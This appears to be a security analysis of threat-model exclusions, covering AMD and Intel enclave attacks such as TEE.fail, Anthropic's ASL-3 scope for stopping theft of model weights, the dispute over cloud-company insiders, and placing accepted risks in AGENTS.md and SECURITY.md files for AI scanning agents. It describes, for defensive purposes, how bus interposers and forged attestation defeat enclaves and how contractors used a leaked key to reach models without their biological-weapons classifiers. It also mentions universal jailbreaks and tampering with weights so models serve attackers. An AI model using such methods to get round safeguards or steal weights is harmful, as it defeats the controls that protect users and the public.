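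AMD's reply to TEE.fail excludes more than the threat model it cites. The 2020 white paper treats cold-boot attacks, which are physical, as in scope. Its example of an excluded attack is corrupting memory over the bus, which TEE.fail does not do. AMD slides by Singh word the exclusion more broadly, as "attacking voltage/data buses while system is running", which would cover TEE.fail. A customer who had read only the white paper could reasonably have thought that encryption protected data from someone listening on the bus.

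The exclusion has also been less firm in practice than these replies suggest. AMD had fixed BadRAM with new firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another attack that required physical access and lay outside the company's threat model. AMD had nonetheless released fixes, the earliest in November 2025. By contrast, Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change its memory encryption engine with an update. The makers seem readier to fix a physical attack when a firmware update is enough, even if their threat models exclude it.

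AMD may protect against more physical attacks in its next generation of processors. It lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" as a feature of the EPYC 9006 processors, but doesn't specify which attacks these stop. Until it does, customers shouldn't assume that the mitigations cover bus interposers. AMD planned to launch the largest model in the last quarter of 2026 and to have the full range available in 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*.

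### Is physical access the threat that customers are paying to stop?

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, granted that the attacks need physical access, but called that "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers' own descriptions give some support to this objection. In the same 2021 paper that concedes the weakness, Johnson and colleagues write that cloud companies would like to tell their customers, "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". A company that owns the server and the building can't truthfully say that if the protection fails against anyone who opens the server's case.

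The case for the processor makers depends on separating the cloud company's two jobs. According to Asad and colleagues, who write for the firm Confidential.ai, the company is untrusted in the SEV-SNP model as operator of the hypervisor but trusted as keeper of the hardware. They think the 2025 attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the model. Rob Stubbs, a reader who commented on Schneier's post, added that stopping every physical threat would take tamper-resistant casing like that of a hardware security module. On this view, a TEE mainly protects against malicious software, and the data centre provides physical security.

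That division makes sense for a customer worried about a criminal taking over the hypervisor from abroad, or an administrator snooping from a desk. Neither can attach anything to the memory bus, but without a TEE either could read the customer's data. The product therefore removes a real danger, and probably the more common one.

Declaring physical attacks out of scope makes much less sense for a customer who distrusts the cloud company itself, or a government that can give the company orders. The company employs both the administrator and the technician, and it decides who enters the building. If its managers want the data, protection against the administrator doesn't help, because they can have the technician attack the processor physically.

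Some systems have no data centre to rely on. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks let anyone join with a computer kept anywhere, as long as its attestation is valid. The most likely attacker is then the operator, who has the server at home. Excluding a threat because another body is responsible for it is sound only if that body exists and has taken on the job, and nobody has done so in these networks.

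Forged attestation weakens the makers' case even for customers of a well-guarded data centre, because the attacker doesn't need to touch the servers there. An attacker can buy a similar server, extract its key in private, and use the key to make an unprotected computer look genuine. A dishonest administrator with no access to the server room might then divert a customer's work to that computer. Each maker promises protection against such an administrator, but that protection fails if the customer accepts any machine with a valid certificate.

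AMD's original reason is also weaker now. In 2020 it excluded bus attacks as complex and resource-intensive, but five years later a hobbyist could afford one. The exclusion may still be right for a different reason, such as the cost of redesigning memory encryption, but AMD would have to make that argument, and its 2025 notices only refer back to the old document.

Software attacks can also defeat these products. Tom's Hardware reported that a 2026 attack called Fabricked gave a malicious host access to SEV-SNP memory and let it forge attestation reports without physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret behind attestation on an older AMD generation with software alone. The harm to a customer is much the same as with TEE.fail. But AMD promised to stop attacks from the host's software, so it can't answer that physical security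 is the data centre's responsibility.

### Exclusions that customers inherit

When a supplier excludes an attack, its customers bear the risk, whether or not they have accepted it. Suppose the software company moves its signing key from the rented cabinet into a TEE at a large cloud provider, and an engineer writes in the plan that the provider can't read the key. The company's own entry excludes only physical attacks that score 25 points or more, and an attack within reach of hobbyists may well score less. If it does, the company would be promising to stop a technician with a $1,000 device, using a processor whose maker excludes such attacks. Nobody at the company has accepted that risk, because Helen Marsh's acceptance covers only the risk from a state agency.

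Such a gap is easy to miss because each supplier can describe its own part accurately. The chip maker publishes the exclusion in a technical paper. The cloud provider advertises the chip's encryption, and a business that runs an AI service there tells its users that nobody else can see their conversations. By then the users have no way of knowing that the chip maker left anything out. (The draft SL5 standard for AI companies remarks that commercial threat models commonly exclude physical attacks, so changing suppliers may not help.)

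Repeating the exclusion openly is better, but the exclusion still needs a reason that fits the new setting. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes how to send encrypted AI models to devices and run them inside a TEE. It puts invasive physical attacks out of scope and names TEE.fail and Battering RAM as examples. But edge devices generally sit outside data centres, in offices, shops or customers' homes, where the owner may be the person who wants to copy the model. The argument that a data centre will guard the hardware doesn't apply to them.

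To find out which accepted risks it has inherited, the software company should first identify the exact processor, because the protections differ between generations. It then needs to read the maker's threat model and every later security notice about physical attacks. A certificate or a phrase such as "encrypted in use" is no substitute for these documents. If the service also uses a GPU, the company has to do the same for the GPU and confirm that it is in the same machine as the processor.

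Attestation can also partly show whose machine it is. Intel advises platform owners to identify the platform certificates they hold, so that customers can tell which machines an owner controls. The company could ask its cloud provider for such a list and refuse to send the key anywhere else. Some blockchain projects are adopting similar lists of approved processors, or checks that a machine is in a recognised cloud, according to Chuang and colleagues. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their machines across different makers' TEEs. For AMD servers, the attestation report can also show whether the start-up check for false addresses has run, though Battering RAM can pass a check of that kind.

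The company then has to ask the provider who can open the server, whether anyone does so alone, and what happens to memory modules and servers that leave the building for repair. The contract should include the answers, and the company's plan should list them as assumptions.

The company records any remaining threats in its own list of exclusions, in its own words, with a named owner and a condition for revisiting the decision, such as a cheaper attack or a change in the maker's scope. Marsh may decide that a large provider's guards are good enough. But if the company chose a TEE because it didn't trust the provider, a list of approved machines from that provider won't solve the problem. The company would have to keep the signing key on hardware that someone else guards, or tell its customers that the provider could take the key.

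## Worked case: state attackers and the theft of AI model weights

AI developers also keep valuable secrets on other companies' computers. The most valuable are usually a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a security standard for its weights, which excluded states targeting the company specifically. Anthropic listed the excluded attackers, gave a reason, and set conditions for bringing them back into scope, but people still disagreed about whom the exclusion covered.

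### Why a state would steal a model it can rent

A government agency can use Claude by opening an account, perhaps under a false name, but it still has a reason to steal the weights. An account gives it the model with safeguards attached, including classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a thief who runs the weights on other hardware avoids both the classifiers and Anthropic's monitoring.

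Two products can differ mainly in their safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own report, notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader classifiers, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only because tests showed a leap in its ability to attack computer systems. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

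A thief might even get a model that outsiders cannot pay to use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and generating data. A state that wanted to build its own AI could use a stolen copy for the same purposes.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic tied cases of misuse to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and named Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese labs accused of copying its models. These accusations suggest there is demand for stolen weights, though they don't show that anyone has taken them.

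A theft of weights is also harder to recover from than a theft of the software company's signing key, because Anthropic cannot revoke stolen weights. The stolen copy will keep working, although it will lose value as better models appear.

### Whom the 2025 standard left out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. The ASL-3 Security Standard, the security half of the third level, aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy then divided attackers into groups.

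| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new attack methods or through an insider |
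| Internal employees who are only "basic" insiders, with no access to systems that process the weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request such access, and insiders working for a state |
| Corporate espionage teams | |

This is a better exclusion than "we do not defend against states". An intelligence service that sends the same phishing email to ten thousand companies is in scope, and Anthropic has to stop it. The service falls out of scope only when it puts unusual effort into attacking Anthropic specifically. But the boundary depends partly on the attacker's intentions, which a defender can't see during an intrusion. A limit on effort, like the software company's 25 points, doesn't depend on intentions.

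Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 describes the same scope more loosely. It lists "nation-state attackers" and "APT-level actors" as out of scope, but keeps undifferentiated attacks by state-sponsored groups in scope. Far more than ten non-state groups might count as APT-level, so a reader of that report would expect less protection than a reader of the policy.

The stated reason for excluding these groups was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This reasoning makes most sense given the danger that ASL-3 addresses. A model needs ASL-3 protections if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model might greatly help a terrorist group with two chemistry graduates but add very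 little to what a state with its own weapons laboratories can already do.

Anthropic expected the reason to stop applying at some point, and the policy set two capability thresholds that would require stronger security. A model would reach one of them if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by letting a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs approach the work of a world-class state programme. Anthropic expected to apply ASL-4 protections to such a model.

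The other threshold concerned AI research. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models, which also counts better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it helped compress two years of that growth into one, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year (35 × 35). Such a model would need at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by states. The policy stated both thresholds in advance, and they worked as reopening conditions.

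The policy also required Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to approve the ASL-3 safeguards and re-approve them at least once a year. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. This chain of responsibility is clearer than many companies have for excluding a threat, though most of the people a stolen model might harm have no connection with Anthropic.

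### What the included attackers would face

The ASL-3 standard was built to stop attackers such as a criminal who takes over one employee's account. Under its two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a justification, and get approval from a second person, and the access then expires. The criminal would still lack the second person's approval.

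The other protection limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. In a hypothetical case where the weights take up one terabyte and data can leave at 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs about 28 hours to copy everything. If the limit is a hundred times lower, the thief needs nearly four months and has to avoid notice the whole time. In May 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and said it hoped to lower them until theft without detection became very difficult.

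A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from removing a disk or reading a server's memory on site. Anthropic considered physical attacks, but its examples were coercing employees and breaking into offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment. It treated attacks on cloud providers as a supply chain problem and required its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. People later argued publicly about how far that requirement reached.

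### The footnote on insiders

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote that had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders who were sophisticated, state-compromised, or both. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

Anthropic therefore narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it. The timing could mean that the company changed the standard because it was about to fail it. It could also mean that Anthropic read the standard more closely as it prepared to apply it, and found parts that may not have fit the danger. Nothing Anthropic published shows which happened.

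The change log in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) preserves the reasons Anthropic published. The weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. The employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much because there were only a few of them. The other danger at this level is an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't usually require theft.

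The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but it shows only that they are the more likely route, not that theft is unlikely enough to ignore. A jailbreak posted online might reach thousands of people in a day, while a disgruntled engineer who stole the model file might never show it to anyone. But if the engineer published the file, thousands of people would also have a model without safeguards. Anthropic can strengthen its classifiers against a jailbreak within days or weeks, but it can't recall a published file.

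The wider exclusion also weakened protection against attackers who stayed in scope. An organised crime group is in scope, but an obvious way for it to get the weights is to bribe or blackmail an engineer who can request them. If that engineer counts as a sophisticated insider, the group's best method may be out of scope. The policy didn't state which rule applied when an in-scope attacker used an out-of-scope insider.

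### Who counts as an insider?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had put corporate espionage teams in scope, but it ran its models in Amazon and Google data centres and had just announced that Microsoft would host them too. An executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights, and the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, and concluded that Anthropic was not highly protected against corporate espionage.

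Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. Habryka still objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, with no exception for those who probably wouldn't try, but didn't call its decision reckless.

One Anthropic employee replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, with no exceptions for partners. Another said that Habryka's scenario had been out of scope since the May footnote, because security people commonly use "insider" for anyone with authorised access, including people at other companies. That employee also doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

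Habryka replied that almost everyone consulted had taken "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. Under that definition, Habryka expected about 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders. If the word covered everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines, the number might be 2,000 to 3,000.

The Anthropic employee disputed the larger number, because few people at partner companies were authorised to have the weights. The term "sophisticated insider" was also ambiguous. The employee had taken it to mean someone authorised to access the weights, but the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", and the employee didn't know why it used those words. On the employee's reading, a technician who could reach a server but had no permission to read the weights was still in scope, and the employee believed Anthropic was well protected against such people.

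The three readings put different people out of scope.

| Person | "Insider" means Anthropic's own staff | "Insider" means anyone who can reach the machines | "Insider" means anyone authorised to have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Cloud engineer whom Anthropic has authorised to handle the weights | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
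| Cloud technician who can open the server but may not read the weights | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| Cloud executive who orders that technician to copy them | In scope | Out of scope | In scope, unless the executive has authorised access |

Habryka had the better case about the policy's text, because the footnote was attached to the words "internal employees" and the policy dealt with other companies' computers under a separate heading. It is less clear whether he was right about the actual security. Another participant argued that large cloud companies build their systems so that even operators inside the building cannot read customers' data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such designs, and the attacks on memory wiring described earlier support him. But nobody in the dispute produced evidence that a cloud company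 had tried to take the weights.

Anthropic could have avoided the argument about words with a few more of them. If the employee's later explanation was what the company meant, the policy could have read:

> We protect the weights against everyone who is not authorised to read or copy them. This includes staff of the companies that host our models, even if they can open the servers and their managers tell them to take the weights. We do not protect the weights against people who have that authorisation, whether they work for us or for a host. Fewer than 100 people have it today.

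The number is invented, but some number belongs there. Readers who imagined 50 people and readers who imagined 3,000 would have discovered their disagreement immediately. If Anthropic had instead meant to exclude the cloud companies altogether, a single sentence would have been enough:

> We do not protect the weights against a company that hosts our models, if its executives decide to take them.

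Anthropic's partners might have disliked that sentence, and the company's critics might have quoted it often, but people would have learned from it what they were relying on.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set a security goal that names the threat actors their protections should stop. A vague promise of "strong security" is not enough. But Anthropic's 2025 list also named its threat actors, and this did not prevent the dispute. A regulator who receives such a list should ask whom each name covers, starting with people who work for the developer's suppliers.

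### From a commitment to a recommendation

The Anthropic employee had promised to argue for clearer text in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and changed much more than the footnote. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, doesn't repeat the list of attackers. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan against theft | Its recommendation for the industry |
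|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that theft won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model | Security likely to be "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
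| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research into extreme security, and close monitoring of its own AI development | The same level, with an argument that covers top-tier states and the company's own most trusted staff |

In 2025 Anthropic committed to at least state-level security for models that dramatically accelerated AI research. In the 2026 policy, that level of security is a recommendation that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Targeted state attackers are still out of scope for ASL-3, but Anthropic is no longer committed to ending that exclusion on its own once its models accelerate research that much.

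Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to build defences while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence the rest. A footnote in the 2025 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version builds the whole policy around that possibility, although Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

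Anthropic also had a more practical reason. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a copy of the company's February announcement hosted on another website, cites RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. A promise that nobody can keep has little value, which is a reason to withdraw it.

But the justification has changed. In 2025 Anthropic left these states out because they would gain little from the weights. In 2026 its main reasons are that one company can't stop them and that its competitors may not try. These reasons apply even when a state would gain a great deal, so accepting the 2025 argument doesn't commit a reader to accepting them.

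In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objected that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself. The policy contains some checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review if a report on a model that has crossed the automated research threshold leaves out important information. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. None of these checks requires Anthropic to stop a state from taking the weights, so the criticism holds for this exclusion.

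The recommended level may also be too low to stop the attacker. Only RAND's fifth level is meant to stop the operations that leading cyber powers care about most, and a model that could automate AI research would presumably attract those. Anthropic does say that the required level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of safety rules, so companies inside such a system would not have to treat one another as threats. If such a system had covered the cloud companies in 2025, it might have removed Habryka's scenario by agreement, without making the servers any harder to open.

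### What Anthropic was doing about it in late 2026

Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own. It keeps many of the details secret to avoid helping attackers, and says the goals may change.

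Anthropic has also studied how its work would change under extreme security, including isolated networks, very limited remote connections and matching physical controls. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records the project's history. The company moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September 2026 because it needed staff elsewhere. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work".

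These dates matter because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its main security goal is due some months later. The company expects to have met most of its other goals by then, but the roadmap gives no date for protection against a determined state.

The August 2026 Risk Report also shows that attackers less capable than states still get through. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, which was running without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it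 through an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The contractors were neither Anthropic's employees nor complete outsiders, a group that the 2025 wording handled badly.

### What it might take to stop a state

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026 as version 0.1, attempts to bring the excluded attacker into scope. It comes from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though those listed as contributors don't necessarily endorse the text. The task force wants developers to be able to reach RAND's fifth level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

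The adversary matches RAND's top tier, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The draft's main example of a company that needs this protection is an AI lab close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic recommends the fourth level in roughly that situation, so the two documents differ on how strong the attacker would be or how much protection is realistic.

The draft would put computers that handle protected models in "Red Zones", based on American rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. A Red Zone has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and normally no windows. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and filtered power stops attackers from learning anything from the electricity supply. Nobody may use wireless equipment inside.

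People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone slipping in behind an authorised person. Only staff with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Sensors cover the entrances and the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or fifteen if it is in approved containers. A lone technician with an hour to spare could not secretly attach a device to a server, as one might in an ordinary data centre.

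The most sensitive computers form "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building. They run only software that staff have tested and signed, and a physical limit on outgoing data makes it hard to extract the weights even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. This is a serious burden for companies that train one model across several sites, because those sites normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. The task force concedes that such training may be infeasible under its rules.

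Some of the open questions are basic to the design. The task force doesn't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help. It is unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand a state attacker, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series. It also hasn't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Processors with the required tamper protection may not be ready in time, since hardware features take years to develop.

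Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that the building meets the rules. The task force asks whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. If a cloud company owned the building and employed the certifying officer, its customers would again depend on the good faith of its executives.

The draft is therefore weak evidence that a company could stop a top-priority state operation, but good evidence that defenders have more measures to try. A developer that says no workable defence exists should explain which of these measures it has considered and why they wouldn't help. Many must be designed into a building or processor years in advance, so a developer that waits until it has a dangerous model may by then have no workable defence.

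### Does the thief really gain so little?

Anthropic's original reason for the exclusion, that the model would add little to the excluded groups' ability to do harm, leaves out what happens to the weights after the theft. Let *G* be the harm that the state itself adds by using the model, *q* the chance that the weights then reach other people, and *H* the harm those people would add. The expected harm after a theft is

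*G* + *qH*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *G* is 1 unit of harm because the state already has capable weapons scientists. A terrorist group with the same model would do 100 units of harm, and there is a 5% chance that the weights reach one. The expected harm is then 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units. Anthropic's reason applies only to the first unit, and the other five come from a group that the company had put in scope. With these figures, onward spread adds more expected harm than the state's own use if the chance of spread exceeds 1%.

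Stolen weights could spread if a corrupt official sold them, another government's hackers stole them, or the state passed them to an armed group it supports. But *q* may be small, because a stolen model is worth more to a state that keeps it to itself, and publishing it would help rivals and might reveal the theft. A small group would also need the hardware and skill to run a very large model. These arguments are plausible, but Anthropic didn't make them in the 2025 policy, and a reader can't tell whether the company had considered the question.

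The newer recommendation is that developers argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous "via theft of model weights". This is better because it doesn't specify who the thief is, so a developer who took the wording seriously would have to consider a terrorist group that obtained the weights from a state.

A state also gains more from stealing weights as models improve. A model that only explains known methods may be of little use to a national weapons laboratory, but one that can replace its scarcest experts would be very useful. Anthropic accounted for this in its 2025 thresholds for weapons and AI research. For cyberattacks, it promised continuing assessment in the 2025 policy but set no threshold, and the table of thresholds in version 3.4 has no row for them. Yet an intelligence service would be well placed to use a model as good at attacking computers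 as Mythos 5, since it would have teams ready to do so.

Testing may not show in time how much a state would gain from a stolen model. When Anthropic checked in 2025 whether a model was close to a threshold, it allowed for improvements that a "moderately resourced group" could make after a theft, without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. That is a sensible way to estimate what criminals could do, but a major state could spend far more on improving the model and might combine it with secret data. A test built around a modest group therefore can't confirm that such a state would gain little.

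The gap in ability between states and other attackers is also narrowing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) warns that AI lets attackers work faster and across more targets with fewer resources. In 2025 the company counted about ten non-state groups with state-level abilities. If AI helps fifty more reach that level, an exclusion defined by ability would put them out of scope too. But the original argument for the exclusion was about groups that already had great power to do harm, and a criminal gang with excellent hackers and no weapons scientists might gain a lot from the model.

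Finally, a state that can copy the weights may also be able to change them. Anthropic has considered that sophisticated attackers might alter its models to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals, and it built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from the right weights. This danger doesn't depend on how much a stolen copy would add to a state's abilities, because the harm would come from customers using the altered model. If a developer excludes state attackers because a stolen copy would be of little value to them, the exclusion should therefore cover only theft. The developer needs a separate reason to leave its models undefended against sabotage.

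## Putting accepted risks where automated agents will read them

An AI agent that checks the software company's code for weaknesses won't read the entry that Helen Marsh signed unless somebody puts it where the agent looks. Agents now produce many of the findings, or reported weaknesses that nobody has ruled on yet, that security staff deal with. If the agents haven't read which risks the company has accepted, people have to work out which findings those decisions already cover, one report at a time.

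### How an agent takes in a project's documents

An agent's model relies only on its training and its context, which is the text it receives as input. At the start, the context includes the task, the instructions of whoever runs the agent and, in many products, an instruction file from the repository (the folder that holds a project's code and history). The agent adds the rest as it works by searching for files and opening them.

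OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex, a coding agent, loads instructions before doing any work. Codex looks for a text file named AGENTS.md in the user's own settings, then in each folder from the top of the project down to the one it is working in. It joins these files into one text, in which later instructions override earlier ones. It stops adding files at a default limit of 32 KiB, roughly 32,000 characters of English. If a folder contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex uses that instead of the folder's AGENTS.md. It doesn't treat files with other names as instructions unless the user has listed those names. Codex can still open other files later if it has a reason to look for them.

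Suppose the company keeps its risk register in a spreadsheet on a management drive, and Marsh remembers the discussion behind each entry. Neither the spreadsheet nor Marsh's memory is in the repository, so neither will affect what the agent reports. The company could give the agent a tool for searching the register, but somebody would still have to tell the agent to use it.

Without the entry, the agent has to guess, and it is unlikely to guess correctly. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson point out in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from two open-source foundations, that no outsider can tell an organisation how much risk it is willing to bear, and that AI tools tend to inflate severity. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight models on 240 bug reports whose severity the vendor and the researcher had already agreed. The best prompting method gave the right severity level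 for just under half of them, and every method overrated at least 45%. A recurring mistake was to assume the worst case when information was missing. The models were rating severity rather than scope, but a model that makes this mistake is unlikely to treat a missing defence as a risk somebody formally accepted.

### Four places to put an exclusion

A project's SECURITY.md file explains how to report a vulnerability. People and tools look for this file, so it suits a short public statement of which threats are out of scope. Apache Struts, a web application framework, makes its SECURITY.md the "source of truth" for security scans and reports. Struts also points to it from CLAUDE.md, the file that Anthropic's coding agent loads, because different agents look for different file names.

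A separate threat-model file has room to describe the adversary, the assumptions and the reasons, but an agent that doesn't search for it will miss it, because its name and location vary between repositories. One developer who collected about 500 repositories with such a file found it under names including THREAT-MODEL.md, threat_model.md and ThreatModel.md, sometimes three folders down.

AGENTS.md solves that problem by pointing to the other files. A good example is *Agent guidance* for Apache Tomcat, a widely used program for running Java web applications. In a few lines, it asks agents that scan the code to consult the project's security model before they report anything, and it links to SECURITY.md. That file contains little more than links to Tomcat's website. Tomcat's *Security* explains that the file exists so that agents can "mechanically follow the link" to the real documents.

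Apache Tomcat's security model treats administrators as trusted. The project rejects any report in which the attacker already controls Tomcat's configuration files or logs, but accepts reports in which an attacker tricks an administrator into doing something unintended. It also lists three invalid reports that it receives repeatedly, and warns that it will block email from anyone who keeps sending them.

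An agent without web access can read both of Tomcat's signposts but can't reach the website, and many operators cut off web access as a precaution. Keeping a single official version does avoid conflicts with outdated copies. The curl data transfer project listed sixteen kinds of report as "not security issues" in May 2026 and later had nineteen. Since 26 October 2026 it has also asked for reports of low or medium severity to be filed in public, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. An agent working from a copy made in May would apply an old list and send many reports to the wrong place. The software company can avoid both problems by keeping the official text in the repository and generating any web page from it.

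Apache JMeter, a tool that tests how websites cope with heavy traffic, keeps a threat model, SECURITY.md and AGENTS.md in its repository. Apache JMeter's *docs* describes AGENTS.md as a one-line pointer, but the first draft was longer. When potiuk (2026) proposed the files in *Add draft threat model + SECURITY.md/AGENTS.md discoverability*, another maintainer objected to the licence notice at the top of AGENTS.md, because agents load that file in every session and the project would pay for those words each time.

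Research on such files supports keeping them short. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally followed the instructions in them, but that the files raised costs and didn't significantly increase the share of coding tasks completed. It recommends including only specific instructions that the code doesn't already supply. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise detected no improvement in correctness in three Python projects. Neither paper tested security exclusions, but an accepted risk fits the recommendation well because an agent can't learn from the code what Marsh agreed to.

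Some projects put firmer orders in the instruction file. Apache Logging, which maintains software for recording what programs do, requires an agent to read the security model, the list of known vulnerabilities and the frequently asked questions, and to stop if the finding is out of scope. The company could copy that, but it shouldn't copy a later rule in Apache Logging's *Vulnerability research agent*, under which a problem is not a vulnerability if nobody can propose a fix. The company accepted the risk to its key partly because it can't pay for a fix this year, and the server is still vulnerable.

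The fourth place is the instructions from the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent. OpenAI's Codex Security drafts a threat model from a project's code, lets the user edit it, and uses it in later scans. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends editing the threat model first when the findings seem off. The company accepting the risk would need to edit it, since the draft comes from the code. Anthropic's tool for reviewing proposed code changes also lets operators adjust its filtering rules, according to Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*.

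Amazon's cloud division AWS has a similar product that reads a file named filtering.md. According to AWS's *Review code security findings in GitHub pull requests*, the user can write up to 20 "context hints" of up to 500 characters each, which the agent applies after its first analysis to remove findings that don't matter. The agent reads the file from the project's main branch, the approved version of the code, so a proposed change can't add a hint that removes findings about itself.

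Such instructions reach only the company's own agents. A researcher's scanner won't see them, though it may well read SECURITY.md. The company therefore needs to put the exclusion in the repository and have its agents' instructions point there. It also has to guard these files, because a false exclusion could hide a real weakness. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, advises reviewing changes to agents' instruction files as strictly as changes to the systems that build and release software.

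### Scanners that read curl's policy

In May 2026 an open-source developer ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners over curl's code, which many people and tools had already searched for flaws. The scanners read curl's disclosure policy, which lists sixteen exclusions with a paragraph of reasoning for each. They then demoted a group of findings, in effect labelling them as real bugs worth fixing but not ones curl counted as security issues.

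One scanner found that curl processes the parts of a web form with a function that calls itself for each part, with no limit. It wrote a 150,000-line configuration file and ran curl with it, and curl crashed. The scanner noted in its summary that an attacker would have to get a user to run curl with the attacker's configuration or arguments, which the policy excludes, and it filed the problem as an ordinary bug. It treated a small memory leak the same way.

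The company would want its agents to behave as the scanner did. The scanner tested the problem before ruling on it, cited the rule it used, and kept the bug on a list where someone could fix it.

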